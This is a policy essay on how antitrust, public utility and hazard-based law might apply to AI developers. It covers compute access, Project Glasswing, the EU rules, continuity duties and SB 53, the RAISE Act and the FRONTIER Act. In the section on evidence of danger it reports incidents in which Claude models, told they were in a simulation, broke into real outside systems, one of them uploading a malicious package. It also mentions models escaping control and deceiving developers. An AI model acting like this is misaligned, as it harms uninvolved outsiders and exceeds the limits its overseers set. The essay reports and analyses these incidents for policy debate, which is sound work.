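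Slawson imagines that Microsoft becomes dominant in cloud computing and then cuts off every AI developer except its partner, OpenAI. If Microsoft has spare capacity that it could profitably sell, the excluded developers should win even under the *Facebook* test. If Microsoft needs the computers for its own models, and those models improve substantially as a result, the developers should lose. If the models improve only slightly, Microsoft would probably still win, because the improvement may be a pretext but is at least a conceivable reason for the refusal. Slawson therefore proposes that Congress require "compute neutrality", under which suppliers would sell computing power to anyone willing to pay.

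The case for treating a frontier model as an essential facility is weakest on the first two elements. Several developers have built highly capable models, and a competitor can usually buy access to one of them or train its own. Brookings sees signs that models are becoming a commodity and expects developers to look for profits in applications instead. The third element is easier to meet, since developers commonly forbid distillation. Ordinary access through the developer's servers is also feasible, but handing over the trained parameters would be much more intrusive. The result could change if one developer gained a lead that nobody else could close, but a lead of a few months would be a weak basis for applying a doctrine that developed around bridges and power lines.

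### Who could use Mythos?

Anthropic created an unusually good test of these ideas in April 2026, when it restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It did so because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software.

Everyone outside the programme lacked access, but few of them could have used the essential facilities doctrine, because it protects competitors. A hospital or software company that wanted to check its own systems was a potential customer. The best plaintiff would have been a small security firm whose tools for finding flaws competed with a similar service from Anthropic.

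That firm would first have to identify Anthropic's monopoly. Only Anthropic had Mythos Preview, but every company has a monopoly on its own product, which is the problem Areeda saw in the doctrine. The firm would need to define the facility as something like "a model that can exploit software flaws at this level" and then show that nobody else could reasonably build one.

The evidence suggests that other developers could match Mythos, given time. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much the model helps in practice with discovering them. By September, Meta and Google had both confirmed that their own models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and *The Indian Express*.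 Seven months without a comparable model could ruin a small security firm, but that is very little time for a lawsuit. MCI's 1974 suit against AT&T was still in the appeals court nine years later.

Security is also a legitimate reason to refuse access, because the same ability that made the model useful to defenders would make it dangerous if criminals could use it. The case would probably have failed earlier under the *Facebook* test, since Anthropic had never sold the preview to the firms it excluded.

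The security argument does not justify every refusal, though. If Anthropic had admitted one security company and rejected a smaller competitor with equally good safeguards, the model's danger would not have explained the difference. A developer also has less reason to refuse access altogether once it can offer a safer version. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

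A judge would still be badly placed to decide which organizations could be trusted with the model and to check that they remained trustworthy. In *Trinko* the U.S. Supreme Court warned against this sort of day-to-day supervision. It was more comfortable with cases like *Terminal Railroad*, where a group of companies controlled the facility and the court could order the group to admit an outsider. If the members of a programme like Glasswing jointly decided who else could join, and kept out their own competitors, an antitrust claim would look much stronger.

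### The European alternative

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, imposes a list of duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose services connect businesses with consumers, without requiring a regulator to prove abuse. The Act presumes that a company qualifies if it has either at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and if one of its listed services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.

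Under the European rules, a gatekeeper must let rival services use the same operating system features that its own services use. It may restrict access to these features to protect the system's integrity, but only as far as is strictly necessary, and it has to justify the restriction. This would make a dubious security excuse much harder to maintain than under the *Facebook* test, which requires the excluded rival to disprove the monopolist's reasons. A gatekeeper must also offer its search data to competing search engines on fair terms.

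The Act's list of services includes cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not AI models as a separate category. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be designated as gatekeepers even though they did not meet the numerical thresholds, and aimed to finish in about a year. It also began to examine whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses, and whether chatbot companies are entitled to Google's search data.

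These cases concern the routes to a model's customers and the computers it runs on, which are also where the essential facilities argument is strongest in the United States. Congress could copy the European approach and avoid the proof of monopolization that American antitrust law requires. *Turner* would still apply if the rule burdened speech, so Congress would need hearings and evidence about the particular bottleneck, not just a list of very large companies.

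### What an access rule could cover

The doctrine supports a narrower *access duty* than the sample rule. Congress could forbid a dominant cloud company with spare capacity from cutting off or slowing down a rival AI developer, unless the company can document a security risk. That would regulate the rental of computers, which raises few free speech problems. A duty to sell a model to all lawful customers would go much further, because it would apply even if the developer had no monopoly or the customer was not a competitor.

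Such a rule would be justified only while the bottleneck lasts. Congress could require an agency to review every few years whether rivals still lack alternatives, although the history of unbundling suggests that each review would be challenged in court.

The essential facilities rationale does not support the *content duty*. Must-carry rules escaped strict scrutiny because they applied regardless of what stations said. A rule requiring balanced answers would lose that advantage because it would regulate the content of the answers.

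The doctrine offers very little support for the *testing duty*, because its remedy for a bottleneck is to give more companies access. A model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when rivals can use it too, and ten developers with equally dangerous models would each need to test them, although none had a monopoly. A law can give inspectors access without giving it to the developer's competitors. Brookings argues that open access has to come first because nobody can audit a system that they cannot see or test, but that only justifies access for auditors. Testing would do more to support an access rule than the reverse, because independent results would help a regulator judge whether a developer that refused a rival on security grounds was telling the truth.

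## Public utility law and society's dependence on AI

The essential facilities doctrine protects a monopolist's rivals. Public utility law, the rules on price, access, service and structure for infrastructure businesses, also protects ordinary customers who need the service. Its advocates think AI is becoming a service of this kind. Courts once required a similar argument before letting a legislature control a private price, and they spent more than half a century trying to decide which businesses qualified.

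### From grain elevators to milk

In the 1870s, grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago on its way east. Nine firms controlled the fourteen warehouses that stored it there, and each year they agreed on their charges and published them in the newspapers. Illinois then set a lower maximum. A court fined the partners Munn and Scott $100 for charging their published rate and operating without a licence. They argued that the law deprived them of property without due process.

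The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Borrowing a phrase from a seventeenth-century English treatise on ports, it reasoned that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. The owner of the only wharf in a port, for example, could charge no more than a reasonable fee. The Court thought the Chicago firms were in a similar position because they stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll on every bushel. But its general test was far looser. Property became a public concern when its use was "of public consequence" and affected the community at large, which is true of almost any big business.

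In the 1920s the U.S. Supreme Court tried to narrow the category. In *Wolff Packing* (1923), it rejected a Kansas law that let the state fix wages at a meatpacking plant. It sorted the businesses that qualified into three classes: those with a public grant, such as railways; a few old callings, such as innkeeping; and businesses that had grown into a public role. A business could enter the third class if the public had become "peculiarly dependent" on it, which the Court treated as a question of fact in each case. Four years later, in *Tyson v. Banton*, the Court struck down a New York law that stopped ticket brokers from adding more than 50 cents to the price of a theatre ticket. It said a business does not qualify merely because it is large or because the public benefits from it, and that the owner must in effect have granted the public an interest in its use.

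This was hard to reconcile with earlier decisions. The Court had let Illinois cap Munn and Scott's charges for storing grain, though they had never meant to grant the public anything. It had also let North Dakota cap the charges of a grain elevator that had two competitors at the same railway station.

In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court gave up trying to define which businesses were affected with a public interest. Milk prices had fallen far below farmers' production costs, and after 13 hearings with 254 witnesses New York created a board to set minimum prices. Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, was convicted of selling two quarts of milk and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, which was the minimum price for the milk alone. The Court upheld his conviction. It agreed that the dairy industry was not a public utility and had no monopoly, but held that the state could still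 regulate its prices. There was "no closed class or category" of businesses affected with a public interest, and the phrase meant only that a legislature had an adequate reason to regulate.

Congress therefore needs only a rational reason to regulate the AI industry's prices or service, as it would for milk, and does not have to prove that anybody depends on AI. But *Nebbia* left states free to choose their economic policy only "in the absence of other constitutional restriction", and the First Amendment is such a restriction. In *Tornillo*, the Supreme Court struck down Florida's right-of-reply law regardless of how much readers may have depended on the *Miami Herald*. Dependence can help justify a rule that burdens speech, as it did for Justice Breyer in the must-carry case, but it is not enough by itself.

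### Sitaraman's case for utility regulation

The law no longer requires the label "public utility", so using it is now mainly an argument about policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026), a law professor at Vanderbilt, takes the comparison more literally than Altman may have intended. Sitaraman points out that public utility law has covered banks, airlines, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses, which resembled one another but did not all meet a single set of criteria.

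Utilities are usually inputs to something else. People buy electricity to run a refrigerator, and a law firm buys access to a model to draft contracts. Utilities also tend to be services rather than goods, which gives the provider continuing power over the customer. An AI developer that sells access through its own servers has this power because it can cut a customer off. Sellers of chips, which are goods, generally don't, and a developer can't take back an open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded.

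The remaining feature is that competition works poorly. This can happen because an industry is a natural monopoly, which is disputed for frontier AI, or because a service becomes more valuable as more people join it. Sitaraman also describes "functional monopolies", in which a company has competitors but a particular customer would find it too expensive to leave. A developer could have this power over a hospital that had built its records system around the developer's model, even if the developer had many competitors.

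Sitaraman groups the goals of utility law under industrial policy, fair commercial practices and social aims. The goals include reliable service, protection from monopoly prices and favouritism, universal access, and limits on the political power of the very rich. Many of the rules protect one business from another, and some are meant to make an industry grow faster. The goals can also conflict. For example, New York pursued another of them, preventing destructive competition, by making it a crime to sell milk below a minimum price.

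### Which tools for which layer?

Applying these rules requires deciding which layers of the AI industry need them and which tools suit each layer. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) finds concentration within layers and also across them, where one company owns several layers. Besides utility law, its tools include industrial policy, public options and cooperative governance.

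The usual proposal for chips is industrial policy. Equitable Growth's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain* recommends subsidies for new factories, which would reduce reliance on a few suppliers without requiring any of them to serve particular customers.

The strongest proposed measures target cloud computing. Ali (2025) writes in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the market and are expanding into AI models. Ali would start with interoperability and nondiscrimination rules and keep structural separation in reserve. Sitaraman and Narechania (2023), in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose the same three tools and add public options for cloud computing and data.

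*Structural separation* stops a company that owns infrastructure from competing with the customers who use it. Congress imposed it on the railways in 1906 by barring them from hauling most goods they had produced themselves. Separation removes the motive to discriminate against those customers, so a regulator does not have to catch each instance. But an AI company could no longer design its chips, data centres and models to work together, which may be a large loss in an industry where efficiency matters so much.

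*Nondiscrimination* is milder and does not break companies up. At the model layer, it would protect the many start-ups that build their products on another company's model. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* highlights this dependence as a problem in its summary of a January 2026 paper on "AI neutrality". Nondiscrimination raises the same practical difficulties as common carriage.

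A *public option* is a government service that competes with private ones. It raises the fewest constitutional problems because it does not force a private company to do anything. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Nebbia* that a city could influence private prices by going into business. Harvard's Ash Center calls for publicly owned computing power, data and models, partly to serve researchers whom companies neglect.

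It is unclear whether a government could run such a service well. Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that such proposals often rest on ideas six months out of date, which is "an eternity in the AI industry". A public data centre that took four years to approve and build could open with badly outdated chips. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator also accepts, in *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*, that some forms of public AI may entrench monopolies. This could easily happen if a government provided its public cloud through a large contract with Amazon.

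The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator suggests that Congress could turn stranded data centres into a public cloud after a financial crash. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant companies could absorb their failing rivals in such a crash unless regulators act first.

### Cohen: the infrastructure is the data

Most of these tools concern who gets access to computers and models. In the 2026 article *Public Utility for What?*, Cohen argues that this focus misses the infrastructure that most needs governing, the huge datasets developers use to train their models.

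Cohen starts from the premise that people stop noticing infrastructure once they are used to it, until it breaks. Large datasets have become infrastructure of this kind. Platforms give app makers free software for maps, advertising or logins, and the software sends user data back to the platform. Controlling such data can give a company more power than controlling a physical network. For example, the owner of mapping data can steer drivers through a whole city, while a road's owner controls only the traffic on that road.

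According to Cohen, models inherit problems from data that companies collected to predict and influence behaviour. They produce fictions presented as facts, and sometimes cruel or antisocial content. An access rule guarantees customers equal terms but does not correct these faults. Cohen sees a precedent in energy and water, where utility law proved inadequate for newer problems with how the system is built and where its inputs come from.

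This is a good criticism of the access duty, but the remedy is harder to defend. Officials can measure the lead in drinking water without deciding what anyone may say, but to set a standard for a healthy training set, they would have to decide which writing a model should learn from. That comes close to a content duty. Requiring developers to disclose how they assembled their data, which is also part of Cohen's framework, would be easier to defend.

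### Jayapal's federal charter

The most ambitious proposal in Congress combines utility-style structure with safety rules. On October 1, 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which is not yet a bill. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson, 2026), an announcement from her office, cites national bank charters and the federal testing required for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons as models.

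Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Charters would need renewal every ten years. Each board would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist. High-risk systems would need testing in isolated government facilities and federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

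Representative Jayapal has proposed that a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. She compares this to the separation of commercial and investment banking after the 1929 crash. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, reports that she confirmed at an event on December 1 that Amazon Web Services would have to divest one or the other. Amazon has its headquarters in her district.

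In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal argues that the harms have common causes in market structure, surveillance and the profit motive, so Congress should deal with them together. This is partly right, since a company that owns the cloud, the model and the search engine can push a bad product on people who never chose it. But many of the harms would remain after a breakup. For example, a separate, unionized developer could still train a model that helps somebody build a weapon.

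The separation rule might also apply to the wrong companies. Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework does not define "AI company" or say how the rule would apply to particular corporate structures. Suppose a developer had built its own data centre to avoid relying on Amazon or Microsoft. Read literally, the rule could force it to sell the data centre and go back to renting.

Dependence on a company would also make the penalty harder to impose. Swenson writes that companies that break the rules or endanger the public "get shut down". That threat is credible while customers can do without the company. If hospitals and payment systems relied on its model, a shutdown could hurt the people the charter was meant to protect, and the government would hesitate to order one.

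### How dependent are people on AI?

How many people use a service, how hard it is to switch to another and how much harm its failure would cause are separate questions. For example, a billion people can use a service they would hardly miss, while a few thousand hospital patients may depend completely on a machine that most people have never heard of. The evidence on the three questions also differs a lot.

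AI is very widely used, but only a minority of workers use it daily. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 100 million in 2023. Alphabet said a month later that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Almost every American business uses electricity, whereas Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December show a quarter using AI, with more than 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on their operating profit, no more than before.

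Switching seems to be harder for cloud computing than for models. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) describes changing cloud providers as difficult and costly. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf rented some Claude capacity through other suppliers and offered its users a discount on Google's Gemini. Users who preferred Claude had reason to leave, but the product kept working. A company whose AI agents run its accounts and order its supplies would probably need much more than a week to switch.

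The case for treating AI as a public utility is weakest on evidence that losing access causes harm. On June 10, 2025, a routine software update disconnected many of the servers behind ChatGPT, and users saw errors for much of the day. This was a nuisance but caused no known disaster. A longer interruption came in 2023, when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for four weeks after an order from the country's privacy regulator. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. In a later version of the study with a larger sample, they found that less experienced programmers produced more and better work for a while without ChatGPT. Both results come from a time when models were far weaker and could not work alone for hours, so the same ban would presumably do more harm today.

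Failures lower in the stack have done more damage. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services in Virginia disrupted Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, the AI search company Perplexity and many other services for up to 15 hours. Perplexity's users could not have avoided the outage by switching models within the app. Losing a real necessity is much more harmful. When the Texas power grid failed during a winter storm in February 2021, the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

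### Rules for companies that must not fail suddenly

Bank regulators have more experience with this last kind of harm. Under international standards, they single out banks by size, links to other institutions, complexity, cross-border business and how hard the bank would be to replace. A bank can qualify without being a monopoly or having abused anyone. It must then hold extra capital to absorb losses, and regulators require a plan for winding it down without a bailout.

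The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended the idea to other financial companies whose distress could threaten the country's financial stability. A council of regulators has to designate each company, and these designations can be undone. In 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation of the insurer MetLife, partly because the council had not considered what designation would cost the company. In 2018, after a change of administration, the council released Prudential, the last company still designated.

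The European Union applies similar reasoning to technology suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, financial regulators can designate a supplier as critical after considering what its failure would do to the financial system and how easily banks could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Banks must also plan how they would leave a supplier. In the United States, bank regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks.

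This suits AI better than counting users or measuring a company's market value. A developer whose chatbot helps 200 million people write emails might not qualify, while a much smaller one might if half the country's hospitals used its model to check prescriptions. If the first company were worth $50 billion and the second $900 million, Jayapal's $1 billion threshold would wrongly include the first and exclude the second.

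The comparison with banks has limits. A failing bank can bring down others within days because banks owe each other money, and AI developers have no depositors who might all withdraw their money at once. The closest equivalent is a shared fault. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. If thousands of institutions used the same AI model, a faulty update could cause the same errors at all of them at once, and people might take longer to notice those errors than a crashed computer.

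### Prices, innovation and capture

Price control is the tool people most associate with utilities, but it is probably the worst one for AI. Regulators traditionally let a utility earn a fixed percentage on its invested capital. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that this gives the company a reason to invest too much. Under such a rule, a frontier developer would profit from building another data centre and gain little from learning to train the same model with half the chips. Yoo's objections about unstable technology and demand are also reasons against price control.

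Sitaraman replies that utility law can promote innovation among the businesses that use a service, because those businesses invest more when the service is reliable and fairly priced. That is plausible, so Congress may have to choose between faster progress at the developers and safer conditions for their customers. Rules about reliability and notice interfere with the developers much less than price controls would.

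Regulatory capture is a more serious worry. Sitaraman acknowledges that some people see the whole field as a product of capture, since regulated businesses often benefit. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to American air travel from 1938 to 1978 and admitted no new major airlines. An AI charter could also keep out competitors. A start-up would need an act of Congress when its value passed $1 billion, just as it began to threaten established developers, whose lobbyists would have years of experience. Incumbents have much less to capture in rules that apply automatically, such as a duty to report outages, than in a power to decide who may enter the market.

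### What continuity of service could justify

Society's dependence on AI best supports a rule on continuity of service. Under the Communications Act, a telephone carrier needs the FCC's approval before it discontinues service to a community. A lighter version for AI could require a developer to give customers in critical services several months' notice before it retires a model or closes their accounts, and to keep a plan for maintaining service if it goes bankrupt. Developers routinely retire models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained.

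This is a small part of the *access duty*. It protects customers who already rely on a model and does not entitle anyone else to buy it. Like any access rule, it would need a safety exception allowing a developer to withdraw a dangerous model immediately, with a regulator reviewing the decision afterwards.

The need for reliable service can also justify part of the *testing duty*. A developer that supplies critical services could be required to test its backup systems, check that an update has not made the model less accurate at the customer's task, and report serious outages. But dependence does not justify tests for severe risks, because a reliable model can still be dangerous.

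The need for continuity does not support the *content duty*, because a service can stay online whatever opinions it expresses. A continuity rule is also easier to defend in court because it does not depend on content. Requiring notice and backups is much more like regulating milk than regulating newspapers. The factual basis for such a rule may well strengthen with time, as long as the rule is tied to the harm a failure would cause. For example, if a hospital can switch to a second model in an hour, the government does not need to keep the first one running.

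## Regulating frontier developers for the hazards they create

A reliable, fairly priced model can still help someone build a weapon, and the arguments borrowed from communications law barely address that risk. Many legislators and AI safety advocates start from the simpler principle that businesses capable of seriously injuring outsiders should take precautions, regardless of how many competitors they have or how their products reach people.

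American law already applies this principle to many industries. A plant that holds more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine must generally plan for an accidental release, even if ten other plants in the county hold just as much. The Food and Drug Administration reviews a new medicine before anyone can sell it. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies both the design of an airliner and the airline that flies it. None of these rules depends on a monopoly or a scarce resource, and courts usually uphold them if they have a rational basis. The argument for similar rules on AI depends on how dangerous frontier models are.

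### How good is the evidence of danger?

California's legislature named three hazards when it passed SB 53: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over a model. The evidence is most direct for hacking. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta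 and Google confirmed break-ins during tests of their own models.

The victims were outsiders who had never agreed to take part in a test, which is the usual situation for safety regulation. But no reported loss came close to the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage SB 53 is concerned with. The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from tests of how well models answer dangerous questions, because the decisive experiment would be unethical.

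Experts disagree sharply about how much harm to expect from AI. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that even the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award disagree. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton believe that AI threatens humanity's existence and that governments should act immediately, while Yann LeCun finds these fears ridiculous. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, acknowledge the disagreement about the probability of severe harm but argue that legislators need not wait for a disaster, because simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries are evidence too.

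The disagreement matters more for expensive rules than for cheap ones. Suppose a testing programme costs $10 million a year and would prevent an accident that costs $1 billion. The programme pays for itself if the chance of the accident is more than 1 percent a year. If the chance is one in 100,000, the programme prevents an average of only $10,000 in losses a year. Nobody can say with much confidence which figure is closer to the truth. Incident reporting costs far less, so it is easier to justify. The reports would also help to narrow the disagreement.

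### Why regulate the whole company?

The misconfigured tests were failures of a company's procedures as well as its models. A year earlier, in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had argued that the law should cover large developers as companies instead of covering particular models or uses.

A rule about a model's properties does not cover many of the ways a developer can cause harm. The developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish the internal body that reviews risky decisions. Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable AI agent that lacks secret biological information and a much weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable when tested separately,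 but the agent could use the weaker model to get that information.

Model-based rules must also define what counts as a *new* model, which is hard because developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their existing models. Requiring a full report after every small adjustment would be absurd, but a looser definition might miss an important one. A company-wide rule could instead require reports at regular intervals, plus an extra one whenever the developer makes a decision likely to add substantial risk.

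Legislators could instead write a law that applies only once a model shows dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. They also doubt that training compute is a good substitute for measuring danger, partly because newer models improve when they use more computation on each answer.

Use-based rules, which cover activities such as hiring or lending, have different problems. Users are badly placed to detect whether training has made a model prone to deceive or blackmail them. Use-based rules can also apply very broadly. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required businesses to assess the impact of AI decisions that materially affect someone's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a firm might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides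 who sees the advertisement.

Their sample rule would cover any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a calendar year on developing general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than changes in how engineers train models, and a high threshold spares start-ups. A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one.

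Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks rather than drug companies. A drug already on sale seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. A widely used AI model is more like the financial product because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it. The paper describes a range of possible rules, from disclosure, through risk officers and outside auditors, to the constant government inspection that nuclear plants face, but does not choose how strict the rules should be.

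This approach works worst if dangerous abilities become cheap to develop. A company that spent $50 million on a model capable of helping terrorists would fall far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might then be inadequate and admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at those companies first.

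### The laws already adopted

California, New York and the European Union have all adopted rules based mainly on hazard.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model threshold** | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations | Presumed above 10^25 training operations; the European Commission can designate others |
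| **Company threshold** | Heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue | None |
| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk summaries, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
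| **Stated danger** | Hacking, biological attacks, loss of control | Much the same as California | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Status in December 2026** | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |

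The two American laws combine a model threshold with duties that cover much of the company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of combination a sensible intermediate step. A spending threshold would also cover developers whose leading models fall below the compute threshold. New York's law also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

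The European rules are closer to the *testing duty*, because they require the developer to evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds. They also cover more than rare catastrophes. When the European Commission decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, it can consider how many businesses and consumers use it. A developer can therefore face these duties partly because many people would suffer if its model went wrong. Europe's rules for critical technology suppliers rest on similar reasoning. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model does not pose a systemic risk.

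California's SB 53 draws heavily on the report by Bommasani and colleagues. Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties and similar harms. The report recommended "trust but verify", with published safety information, whistleblower protection, incident reports and independent checks. SB 53 adopted most of this but does not require an independent audit, so the public must still largely trust the developer's account of its own tests.

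California's law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It separately covers models that deceive their developers in ways that reveal a greater risk of catastrophe. Since nobody reported injuries from the 2026 break-ins and Anthropic found no concealment, California probably could not have required a report on them. That is a serious weakness in a law meant to give early warning, because near misses happen much more often than disasters.

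Neither state requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds, would go further by forbidding a large developer to use or release a frontier model that poses an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The ban on *use* matters because a developer can give a model important work inside the company long before customers see it.

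### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, would add the outside checks that California left out. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds to keep the law covering the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. BillTrack50 adds that the very largest developers would face ongoing assessments by licensed private organizations, and that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

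The bill also defines incidents more broadly than California does. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists "loss of control" without requiring an injury. Lawyers might still argue about whether a model that carries out its test instructions on the wrong network is out of control. After an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. OpenAI supports independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026, and neither chamber has passed it.

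Anthropic has circulated a different bill, which *Politico* published on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its main provisions. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale SB 53 uses, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

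Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm that leaving the model available might cause. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim considers the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research.

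A good argument for involving a judge is that an official who can halt a model by declaring it dangerous can also threaten a developer for political reasons, much as the FCC's critics say it is doing to ABC. But a court hearing takes time, and a model that has started attacking other computers may do most of its damage within hours. Congress could let the department suspend a model for a few days and require a court order to extend the suspension, with the judge weighing the harms on both sides.

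Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". After safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the wording that overrides state laws, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Senate negotiators have worked on a stricter draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding standards written by the government rather than the companies. In its letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), the coalition cited the summer's incidents and complained that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

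### Private certifiers, a public register or the courts

People who agree that AI is hazardous still disagree about who should set the safety standards. Government agencies have too few AI specialists, and much of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a developer that met a body's heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models.

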